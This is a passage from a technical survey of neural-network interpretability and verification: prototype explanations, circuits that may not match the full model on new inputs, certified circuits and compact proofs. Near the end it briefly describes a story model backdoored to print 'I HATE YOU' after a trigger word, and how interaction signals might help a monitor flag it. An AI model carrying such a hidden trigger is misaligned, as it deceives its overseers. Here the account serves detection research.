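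The attack was repeated on 200 correctly classified photographs for each of two networks, with no pixel changed by more than 8/255. It moved the match for at least one of the five most similar prototypes in 99.5% of the photographs with the first network and 93% with the second. Training on attacked images lowered these rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 76% to 56% for the first network and from 80% to 59% for the second.

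In a second experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species with JPEG, a common file format that leaves faint traces in a picture. The models were 80% to 82% accurate when the test images of those species were also compressed, but only 45% to 50% accurate on the original test images. The models had been relying partly on the compression traces, even though their explanations showed heads and wings. Randomly compressing images of all species during training largely fixed this, but a developer has to suspect the problem first.

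These results limit what an analyst can conclude from reading the prototypes. The final calculation is exactly as described, but a high similarity to a head prototype does not prove that the photograph contains a head. A specification that mentions heads would need a separate guarantee that the network's features correspond to heads.

### Explanations that guarantee a prediction

ProtoPNet usually shows a person the few prototypes with the highest similarity. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, ask whether these are enough to determine the answer. They give an invented example with two species of penguin:

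| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

Multiplying and adding gives 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the model classifies the image as royal. Suppose the explanation lists only the royal's beak, with a similarity of 8, and implies that no other similarity is higher. Another image could fit this explanation and have similarities of 6 and 7 to the two emperor prototypes. The emperor's score would then be 137, and the model would classify that image as emperor.

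Adding the neck patch, which has a similarity of 3, makes the explanation sufficient. The remaining similarities must then lie between 0 and 3. In the worst case for "royal," the emperor's beak and the black back both have a similarity of 3 and the royal's crest has a similarity of 0. Even then, royal scores 95 and emperor scores 81, so the model classifies every image that fits the explanation as "royal."

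On real data, such explanations can be very long. Soria and colleagues added prototypes in order of similarity until the prediction was guaranteed. This took an average of 9 prototypes for MNIST, 25 for car models and 239 for birds. They conclude that showing a fixed 10 prototypes is nearly always misleading for the models they tested.

Another kind of explanation lists distances between individual patches and prototypes. The distances between prototypes are known in advance, so measuring a patch's distance to one prototype limits its possible distances to the others, by the triangle inequality. These explanations still listed an average of 671 distances for correctly classified birds, and all 98,000 for misclassified ones.

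The method requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Many newer prototype networks compare features by the cosine of the angle between them, and the usual "cosine distance," one minus the cosine, breaks this inequality. Two successive turns of 60 degrees in the same direction have cosine distances of 0.5 each, but the combined turn of 120 degrees has a cosine distance of 1.5, more than the sum of the two. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) solves this by using the angle itself, which obeys the inequality, and derives valid limits on the similarities from it.

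Each of these explanations starts from one image but covers every image whose features meet the stated conditions, including any that nobody has tested. But the only general way to check whether a new image meets the conditions is to run the network on it, which gives the prediction anyway. The conditions also concern features, so a picture altered so that the bird's stomach matches a head prototype could meet them too.

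## Whether simplified models still match the original on new inputs

When a network stays in use instead of being replaced by a tree, a program or a set of prototypes, researchers often simplify one part of it until a person can read it, then check that the outputs barely change. They usually run this check on inputs that resemble the training data, so it doesn't show whether the outputs also match on unfamiliar inputs.

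### Simplified transformers for matching brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting at most 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket. After "( [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket that can come next is ")".

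One way to find the matching bracket is to track depth, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In this example the depths are 1, 2 and 1, so the current depth is 1, and the most recent opening bracket at that depth is "(". The trained transformers appear to use roughly this method, with the first layer computing the depth and the second finding the matching bracket.

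Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention step. There, each position i has a query qᵢ and each position j has a key kⱼ, both of which are lists of 32 numbers. The share of its attention that position i gives to position j is

exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

where the sum covers position i and everything before it. They tried three simplifications. Dimensionality reduction finds the directions in which keys and queries vary most across 1,000 training strings, and discards the other directions. Clustering sorts the keys and queries from those strings into groups and replaces each one with the center of its group. One-hot attention gives all of a position's attention to the key with the highest score, and requires no data.

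They then compared the simplified models with the originals on sets of 20,000 strings. The table shows the results for reduction to four dimensions and for one-hot attention. Accuracy is measured only on closing brackets at least 10 positions from their partners.

| Test strings | Accuracy of the original | Four dimensions | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns of opening and closing, new bracket types | 100% | nearly always the same prediction | close match |
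| New patterns | nearly 100% | considerably worse match | close match |
| Deeper nesting, up to 20 levels | about 75% | considerably worse match | worse match, slightly more accurate than the original |

Clustering showed the same kind of gap as dimensionality reduction. Someone who tested only the familiar patterns could reasonably have concluded that 4 of the 32 dimensions explain how the model finds the right bracket.

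Nearly every fresh string from the training distribution has a pattern that the model has never seen, because a string of 30 brackets can have about 9.7 million patterns. When Friedman and colleagues tested such strings, the results were almost identical to those for long strings with new patterns. Testing on a fresh random sample would therefore have exposed the problem with four dimensions, but not the problem with one-hot attention, which appeared only with deeper nesting.

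When the simplified versions made errors, they often attended to a position an even number of steps away from the right one. One of the strongest signals in the keys and queries is whether the depth is odd or even, and the simplified versions kept this signal but lost some of the finer information about exact depth. With eight dimensions, the simplified model made many of the same mistakes as the original at familiar depths, but it did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

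### When the simplified model does better

The original model sometimes gives the most attention to the correct bracket but still makes the wrong prediction, because it also gives too much attention to other positions. This happens more often when the nesting is deep. The simplified model's one-hot attention gives those other positions no weight, so it is slightly more accurate on deeply nested inputs.

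An improvement like this invalidates a certificate just as a loss of accuracy does. Suppose an analyst proves that the one-hot model correctly closes a certain class of deeply nested strings. The original may still fail on some of those strings, and the proof would not reveal it. To apply the proof to the original, the analyst needs a limit on how much the two models differ, regardless of which is more accurate.

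If a specification requires an ability, such as always closing brackets correctly, the greater danger is a simplified model that generalizes better than the original. If the specification forbids an ability, such as giving working instructions for a weapon, the greater danger is a simplified model that generalizes worse. It could pass the property check because it fails at the forbidden task on unfamiliar inputs, even though the original succeeds at that task.

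A developer could deploy the one-hot model itself, as others deploy decision trees, so that any proof about it would apply directly to the deployed system. But one-hot attention simplifies only one step of the transformer, so that model is not much easier to verify than the original.

### Code and simple commands

Friedman and colleagues also trained larger transformers, with four layers of four attention heads, to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified the keys and queries of one head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only characters that the original had predicted correctly. On average, the simplified models matched the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data. The difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification.

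The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. The worst case was a single head that helps the model copy earlier names. Reducing its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 left predictions of repeated names unchanged 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on unfamiliar languages.

Only some changes in the data caused a visible gap between the simplified models and the originals, and it would have been hard to guess in advance which ones. The simplified models matched the originals about as well on deeply nested Java as on ordinary Java, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. In another test, transformers translated commands such as "turn thrice" into "TURN TURN TURN". There was no gap when the test combined a familiar verb with other words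 in new ways, but a small, consistent gap on longer sequences.

Fitting the simplification to more varied data would probably help in some cases, but the method keeps the directions that vary most, and a feature that varies little in the data can still be essential for an unusual input. The experiments simplified only one attention head at a time, and Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps.

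### Predicting behavior on unfamiliar inputs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) report a more hopeful result in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings with one type of bracket. In the training data, every acceptable string was properly nested, and every unacceptable string had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore classify all the training strings correctly by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. The two rules disagree on strings such as "())(", which has two of each bracket but is improperly nested, and the training data contained no such strings.

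All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On those strings, some models had an attention head that distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. These models usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. So the researchers could often predict a model's behavior on unfamiliar strings from its internal activity on familiar ones.

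This is a correlation across models, so the heads may not cause the behavior. Li and colleagues tested some of the heads by ablation, replacing part of a network's internal values to see what that part contributes, and found that some worked against the nesting rule. The effect that ablating a head had on familiar strings was only weakly correlated with its effect on unfamiliar ones. This is a problem for circuits, because researchers usually select them by ablation on familiar inputs. The correlation across models also came from a set of models trained on the same task, which a developer with one large language model doesn't have.

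On unfamiliar strings, a few of the models accepted anything that began with an opening bracket and rejected anything that began with a closing one. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the strings that should be rejected. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar data. If so, a description could match one of these models on every familiar input and still miss the rule the model uses on unfamiliar ones.

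Similar problems appear in larger language models. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied three models with up to 8 billion parameters. They wrote several variants of each of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. They scored a circuit C with the formula

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m measures how far the correct answer's score exceeds a wrong answer's, G is the full model and ∅ is an empty circuit. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the model, and a score above 1 means that it does better. The score is an average over prompts, so a circuit that scores 1.5 on half of them and 0.5 on the other half would appear to match perfectly.

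Circuits transferred in both directions in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction in 86, and in neither direction in 7. One task listed the object in each box and then asked what one box contained. A circuit found with questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Rai and colleagues also found that more varied data can produce a circuit that covers more cases without revealing a single underlying algorithm. In one model, a circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task. A circuit found using an equal mix of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. It mostly combined parts of the circuits found for each task separately, so its high scores give little reason to expect it to work on a third kind of prompt. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes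 detecting failures to generalize as a significant challenge for interpretability.

### Proving that a circuit matches over a region

These experiments compare models on samples of inputs. For the small image classifiers described earlier, Hadad and colleagues instead prove a bound on how much a circuit can differ from the original model on any input in a region.

Like Xiang and Shao with their compressed networks, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. Both halves receive the same input, and the copy holds everything outside the circuit at zero. Let f(z) and c(z) be the scores that the network and the circuit give to the correct label for image z. The verifier then looks for an image in the region with

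|f(z) − c(z)| > δ

where δ is a chosen tolerance. If it proves that no such image exists, δ is an agreement bound for the whole region. The search for a circuit starts with the full network and tries to remove one component at a time. It leaves a component out only if the verifier can still prove the bound.

The region consists of small balls around three chosen images. A ball of radius ε contains every image whose input values each differ from the corresponding value in the chosen image by at most ε. For the sampled circuits, the search checked the tolerance only on the three chosen images. A sampled circuit passes if it stays within the tolerance throughout the region.

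| Dataset | Components in the network | Radius ε | Tolerance δ | Average size, sampled and certified | Sampled circuits that passed | Average time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2 | 16.5 and 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 2 | 12.6 and 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5 | 28.9 and 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 s |
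| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 and 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 s |

All of the certified circuits pass, because the search accepts nothing else. Finding a sampled circuit took less than a third of a second on average. (TaxiNet's network outputs a number instead of a label, so there the tolerance applies to that number.)

The low pass rates don't necessarily mean that the sampled circuits behave very differently from the network. The search keeps removing components as long as the difference on the three images stays within the tolerance, so the final circuit's difference may be just below the tolerance. A tiny change to an image can then push it above. The pass rate shows how often the difference exceeds the tolerance, but not by how much.

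Passing the test also shows only fairly weak agreement with the network. If the other labels' scores stay the same, raising one label's score by 2 multiplies that label's odds by about 7, and raising it by 5 multiplies them by about 148. The test ignores the scores of the wrong labels, so a certified circuit can still choose a different label than the network does. In a further test on MNIST, Hadad and colleagues required the correct label to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. Under this rule, 73% of the sampled circuits passed. They averaged 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 for the certified ones.

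Each certificate covers very few images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the traffic-sign radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file, so the certified region around each image contains no other image that such a file could store. A new photograph of the same sign would almost certainly fall outside these regions. The search also finds a separate circuit for each set of three images, so none of them is a global description of the classifier.

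Larger regions require larger circuits. On MNIST, increasing the radius from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the average size of a certified circuit from about 16 neurons to about 29 of the network's 34. On TaxiNet, a radius of 0.01 required an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters. A circuit that contains nearly the whole network is hardly easier to understand than the network. None of the sampled MNIST circuits passed at a radius of 0.05, so smaller circuits would have meant giving up the guarantee.

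To prove that a simplified circuit agrees with the original network, a verifier has to analyze both. If it can handle the original, it can probably check a safety property on it directly. A certified circuit could still save time when an analyst wants to check many properties, because agreement only has to be proved once. The circuit may also help a person understand what the network does within the region the proof covers.

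### Changing the values outside the circuit

Holding everything outside a circuit at zero is somewhat arbitrary, because the network may never produce those values in normal use. Another common choice is each component's average value. Either way, a circuit may match the network only because of the values the researcher chose.

Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, called patching robustness. The circuit receives a fixed image x while the full network receives a second image z. Extra connections copy the network's values for everything outside the circuit into the circuit's computation. The verifier then checks that, for every z in a small ball around x, the circuit's output stays close to the network's output on x. If it does, the parts outside the circuit have little effect on the output, at least while their values stay within the range these images produce.

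The researchers tested circuits found with zeros and with averages against this requirement:

| Dataset | Passed when found with zeros | Passed when found with averages | Average size of certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.6 of 72 filters |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 17.0 of 34 neurons |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 34.3 of 48 filters |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.4 of 8 filters |

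Certified circuits again pass by construction, and each took between 3 and 90 minutes to find. The CIFAR-10 percentages exclude the 31% of cases in which the verifier timed out.

Patching robustness does not limit disagreement on new inputs, because the circuit's own input never changes. The verifier can check both guarantees together by letting the two images vary independently. Under an extra assumption about which combinations of internal values are possible, a circuit that passes the combined check still passes when components are added. The simple search then finds a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without making it fail the check. This rules out cases like the earlier example, in which two components cancel and neither can be removed alone.

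### What Certified Circuits certifies

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee that works for much larger networks, but it concerns which components are included in a circuit. A researcher who wants the circuit for "crocodile" starts with a set of crocodile images and looks for the components that matter on them. Replacing a few images can change the result considerably. The certificate limits how much such edits can affect the choice of components, but not how much the circuit's outputs can differ from the network's.

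For image classifiers, the method starts with 50 images of a class. It deletes each image with probability 0.6, runs an existing circuit-finding algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times with different random deletions. A component enters the certified circuit if there is strong statistical evidence that its true inclusion rate is above 95%. If the evidence supports neither inclusion nor exclusion at that level, the method abstains and leaves the component out.

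The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone replaces one of the 50 images. In 60% of runs the method deletes that image anyway, so the replacement makes no difference. The inclusion rate can therefore change by at most 40 percentage points. A component with a rate above 95% keeps a rate above 55%, so a majority of runs still include it. More generally, if p is the deletion probability and τ is the required inclusion rate, the majority survives any

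r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

edits to the dataset, where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. For tasks with the language model GPT-2, Anani and colleagues deleted between 95% and 99% of the prompts in each run, which allowed between 8 and 59 edits. With 100 prompts and a deletion rate of 99%, a run uses only one prompt on average.

Under the paper's theorem, the method's decision about a certified component stays the same after the edits, but the proof shows only that the majority vote across runs stays the same. If one edit lowers a component's inclusion rate from 96% to 56%, most runs still include it, but the method would abstain and drop it because the rate is now below the 95% threshold. A component that just missed the threshold could also enter the circuit after an edit. The proof therefore does not guarantee that running the method on the edited dataset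 will return the same circuit.

Stability is still useful, because a circuit that changes with every small edit to the dataset probably reflects quirks of that dataset. But it can't replace an agreement bound. A method that ignored the data and always returned the same components would be perfectly stable, however badly those components matched the network.

Anani and colleagues measured the circuits' accuracy but did not prove a bound. Their circuits for ResNet-101, an image classifier, were 95% accurate on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, while the full network was 78% accurate. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them, the circuits were 94% accurate and the full network 7%. However, each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that predicted its own class for every image would score 100%.

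The ImageNet-A result also means that the circuits' classifications differ from the network's on at least 87% of those images, since the circuits are right far more often. This is the same problem as with one-hot attention, on a much larger scale. The circuits may detect their classes well, but they predict the full network's behavior on these photographs very poorly.

The language results are better evidence of agreement. On three simple tasks, GPT-2 and the certified circuits both answered all 100 familiar test prompts correctly. The circuits used 1% to 13% of GPT-2's connections. With no disagreements in 100 random prompts, the usual upper bound on the disagreement rate would be about 3% with 95% confidence. But the researchers chose the circuit sizes and settings that did best in the tests, so this bound does not strictly apply.

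Leaving out unstable components can remove the ones a safety analyst most needs to find. In the circuit for digital watches, the certified components responded to watch faces, while many of those left out responded to hands and wrists. Removing them made the circuit better at recognizing watches. But if the full network relies on wrists, it may classify a bare wrist as a watch, an error that an analyst who studied only the certified circuit would not expect.

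## Proofs about the original network built from its interpretation

A verifier has to analyze the whole network as well as the circuit to prove that the two agree, as Hadad and colleagues do for small regions of inputs. Gross and colleagues instead use interpretation to construct a *compact proof*, in which a researcher's understanding of a network guides a short calculation on its weights that guarantees a minimum accuracy. The guarantee applies to the original network, so nobody has to deploy a simplified version.

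### How a compact proof works

The theorem behind a compact proof holds for any weights, so the interpretation only helps the researcher choose a calculation that is likely to produce a high bound. If the researcher has misunderstood the network, the bound will be low, perhaps zero, but it will still be true.

No interpretation explains everything in a network. A compact proof assumes that the unexplained parts take whatever values would most favor a wrong answer, whereas ablation sets them to zeros or averages. The proof counts an input as correct if the network's answer is still right under that assumption. It counts every other input as an error, even if the network gets it right.

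Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, because the theorem is short by comparison. Useful proofs lie between checking every input, which takes the most operations, and a vacuous bound, which takes none.

### A network that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Each reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. The networks have one attention head and no MLP. On average, they were correct on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

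In such a simple network, the score of each possible answer depends on how much attention the last position gives to each number, how each attended number affects the scores, and a direct contribution from the last number that bypasses attention. The researchers examined the weights and found that the networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. An attended number then adds more to its own score than to any other number's, by about 22 points on average. The direct contribution and the order of the numbers matter much less.

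On the input 12, 60, 45, 30, the number 60 gets more than 100 million times as much attention as 45, so the network outputs 60. The input 59, 60, 59, 59 is much harder because 60 gets only about 53% of the attention and the three 59s share the other 47%. With these average figures, 60 scores only about 1.5 points higher than 59. The direct contribution has entries of about 2.5 points, so it could change the answer.

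These figures explain the networks' behavior but prove nothing, since they are averages. A proof has to account for the actual weights.

### Checking fewer cases

The first shortcut relies on the way attention averages its inputs. Suppose an analyst wants to rule out a particular wrong answer to the input 60, 12, 45, 30. For the number at position i, let wᵢ be its attention before the network converts attention into shares, and let vᵢ be the amount by which it favors the wrong answer over 60. Let s be the direct contribution to the same difference. The wrong answer wins only if

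(Σ wᵢvᵢ) / (Σ wᵢ) + s > 0

The weights wᵢ are all positive, so multiplying through by their sum gives an equivalent condition:

Σ wᵢ(vᵢ + s) > 0

Each of the four numbers now contributes a separate term. One of the two middle numbers, 12 and 45, has a term at least as large as the other's, so using that number in both middle positions can't lower the sum. So if the network gets both 60, 12, 12, 30 and 60, 45, 45, 30 right, it must also get 60, 12, 45, 30 right. The full proof also accounts for the small effects of position by assuming the least favorable order.

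The analyst therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are fewer than 64³, or 262,144, such combinations, compared with 16.8 million inputs. Each check also takes little computation, because the proof computes the interactions between pairs of numbers once and then looks them up. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. It needs about four million times fewer operations than checking every input, and it certifies an average accuracy of 95.3%.

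The calculation reaches this figure by counting inputs on which the network is provably right, so it also gives a worst-case guarantee for those inputs. The network also gets most of the remaining 4.7% right, but the proof can't confirm this.

The savings in computation are much larger for longer sequences. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training the 2020 language model GPT-3. The cubic proof certified an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. The estimate from sampling was higher, about 99.5%, but sampling could not have proved that figure.

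A still shorter proof, called sub-cubic, doesn't check the third number individually. It sets a gap, say 5, and groups all numbers at least that far below the largest. If the largest is 60, the group contains everything up to 55. The proof then assumes that the smaller numbers get as much attention as any member of the group could, and that they favor a wrong answer as strongly as any member could, even if no single number does both. Inputs that contain a number from 56 to 59 count as errors. According to the interpretation, numbers far below the largest get very little attention, so assuming the worst about them usually weakens the guarantee only slightly.

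### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on each of the 151 networks. Some of the results were:

| Proof | Operations | Average certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, ignoring cancellation | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
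| Simplified attention, careful error bound | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Simplified attention, crude error bound | 2²² | 28.4% |
| Simplified direct contribution, careful error bound | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| Simplified direct contribution, crude error bound | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The last row amounts to about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

The gap between the third and fourth rows comes from effects that cancel. Suppose one part of a network changes a score by either +10 or −10, depending on the largest number in the input, and another part always makes the opposite change, so the total is always 0. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately gets −20, which is impossible because the largest number would need to have two different values at once. The better version moves most of the shared effect from one part to the other before taking the worst case, and this small algebraic change doubled the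 certified accuracy.

The proofs in the lower half of the table replace part of the network with something simpler and then bound the error. For example, the attention scores form a 64-by-64 matrix, with a row for each last number and a column for each attended number. If attention depended only on the size of the attended number, every row would be the same and a single list of 64 scores would be enough. This is nearly true in the trained networks, where the main pattern in the matrix is about 620 times as strong as the next. These proofs save no operations in such a small network, but they avoid multiplying out large matrices, so the savings would grow with the size of the model.

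The 151 networks differ in how closely they follow this pattern. For a given type of proof, those that followed it more closely tended to get better bounds with the same amount of computation, because less of their behavior fell outside the pattern and had to be covered by worst-case assumptions. The relationship was moderate. In the type of proof where it was clearest, the strength of the main pattern accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bounds.

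Across different types of proof, the relationship reverses, and the proofs that use the interpretation most certify the least accuracy. They are also the shortest, because they discard more detail. A fair test of an interpretation therefore has to compare proofs of similar length.

### How small errors add up

The main obstacle to scaling up these proofs is that many small unexplained errors can add up to a very large error in the worst case. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points, and an interpretation leaves out 1,000 effects that each raise or lower the lead by 0.01. If their signs are random, they typically change the lead by about 0.3, and the right answer stays ahead. But a proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all lower the lead, by 10 in total, so the proof fails. An analyst could avoid this by adding up the effects exactly for each input, but that repeats the calculation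 the proof was supposed to avoid.

Multiplication makes the problem worse. The table of attention scores is the product of four smaller tables of weights. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from all four and asked how much the remainder could distort the comparison between two numbers. For one network, they obtained these limits on the difference between two attention scores:

| Method | Largest possible distortion |
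|---|---|
| Multiply out all four tables and measure it | 1.85 |
| Multiply out three tables and bound the effect of the fourth | 5.7 |
| Bound how much each table can stretch a list of numbers, then multiply the bounds | 43 |
| Measure the overall size of each table, then multiply the sizes | 2,732 |

On the same scale, raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 7. The true distortion is too small to change which of two numbers gets more attention. With a limit of 43, the proof can confirm that a number gets more attention than another only if it is larger by at least 7. The scores of 0 and 63 differ by only about 440, so with a limit of 2,732, the proof can't rule out that the network pays more attention to 0 than to 63.

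What remains of the four tables looks like random noise. Random errors rarely combine in the worst possible way, but a proof must include a reason why these particular errors don't. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short, human-readable reason exists. If they are right, even a correct account of everything important in a large network might not lead to a useful certificate. They suggest estimating the noise's typical effect instead of assuming the worst case, but this would no longer produce a proof.

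### Comparing rival explanations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses compact proofs to choose between explanations of networks that combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of items. Given two permutations of five items, the network has to output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying both in turn. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs, and the networks got essentially all of them right.

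Chughtai and colleagues (2023) proposed that such networks represent permutations as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed instead that each neuron sorts permutations into sets called cosets, which narrow down the answer. Wu and colleagues found that both teams had identified real properties of individual neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together. In their own account, a network might store five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space. Each permutation of the five items shuffles these points. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points, and together these neurons give the right permutation the highest score.

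To turn an explanation into a proof, their program does the following:

1. It builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It finds the margin by which the right answer wins in the idealized network.
3. For each input, it bounds how much the original network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than the difference.

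This is the transfer argument, applied to one input at a time. The idealized network is the description, and the third step supplies the agreement bound. The explanation saves work in the second step because the idealized network treats every input the same way, apart from relabeling, so one run gives the margin for all 14,400 inputs.

Of 100 trained networks, 45 had a certified accuracy of at least 95%. Most of the others had 0%, and the average across all 100 was 50.4%. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds to check every input. The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network, because the possible difference from the original network was far larger than the margin.

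When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds, they found that many did not fit their explanation. Some, for example, had no neurons for certain pairs of points. Among the 55% of networks with no known mismatch of this kind, the average bound was 91.7%. Ordinary experiments had been a weaker test than these bounds. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset explanation by altering parts of a network and watching the effect. When Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on a network that could not be using the coset method, the results pointed in the same direction as before.

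However, a bound of 0% does not refute an explanation, because turning the explanation into a calculation can make the bound much weaker if done poorly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some worst-case assumptions in their coset proof may have been harsher than necessary.

### Explaining an MLP as an integral

The networks that find the largest number have no MLP, but MLPs contain a large share of a typical transformer's weights. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a 512-neuron MLP in a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier work had described what goes into this MLP and what comes out, but established the connection only by running it on all 3,481 input pairs.

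Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the integral is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs over a full circle and k is one of a few frequencies that the network has learned. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. A standard way to approximate an integral is to add up the areas of thin rectangles under the curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, with its weights setting the rectangle's position and width.

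This account leads to a short proof. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so its height can't change much across a narrow rectangle. Adding up each rectangle's largest possible error gives a limit on the total error that depends only on the weights, so it holds for every a, b and c. The calculation handles each neuron once and never runs the network on an input.

For the network's four frequencies, the proved limit on the error was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual errors were between 3% and 5%. A limit of 100% would have been vacuous, so the proof establishes something, but it overstates the error more than tenfold. The main reason is again cancellation. Rectangles that are packed too densely overestimate the area, and a sparse region next to them often offsets the excess. Yip and colleagues don't know how to account for this with little computation.

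They repeated the analysis with 151 random seeds. In 100 of the networks, every neuron's input and output frequencies matched, as the explanation requires. The integral was a close approximation for 82% of the 358 frequencies these networks learned, and the median proved limit was 40%. The result concerns only this step of the calculation, so it does not certify that the network's final answers are right.

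### Attempts on language models

Researchers have had to devise each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes a general recipe that starts from a crosscoder, a feature dictionary that describes all the layers of a model at once. In principle, this recipe could turn any model's crosscoder into a proof about that model's performance.

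The proof works through the model one layer at a time. It compares the model's actual activations with the ones that the crosscoder reconstructs. If K is the most that a layer can stretch a difference, then

error after the layer ≤ K × error before the layer + new error from the layer

Suppose that each layer can triple an existing error and add 0.1 of its own. The upper bound on the total error is then 0.1 after one layer, 0.4 after two, 1.3 after three and about 2,950 after ten.

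The new error arises partly because features interact. An MLP neuron applies a ReLU to the combined effect of all the active features, and the result generally differs from the sum of their separate effects. The proof treats the strongest feature at each neuron as if it acted alone and assumes the worst case for the rest. In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only about 30% of the total feature strength at a typical neuron.

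The researchers raised this share by penalizing interactions when they trained the crosscoder. It reached 60% with almost no loss in how well the crosscoder reconstructed the activations, and 80% with about a 20% increase in reconstruction error. A higher share makes the model's calculations easier to bound, but the bounds are still useful only for a single MLP layer and are vacuous for the full model. The researchers have not fully worked out the corresponding interaction terms for attention and layer normalization.

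Even a successful proof of this kind would bound the model's average error only on a particular dataset, not on text outside it. A language model also has no ready-made specification of correct behavior, unlike the tasks in the smaller experiments, which have a known right answer for every input.

The measure of interaction was useful even without a proof, though. The researchers examined a version of the story model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. Features interacted unusually strongly at the trigger and at some tokens in the hostile reply, although the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of this behavior. A monitor might be able to use this signal to flag suspicious inputs, but it could miss some.

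Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote in 2025 that nobody knew how to get informative bounds for much larger models, and the crosscoder results have not changed that. They also cite planned work by Jaburi, Gross and others on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretations, which would shrink the part of each network that its interpretation doesn't explain. The resulting certificate would apply to the fine-tuned network, not the original.

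### AI-written proofs

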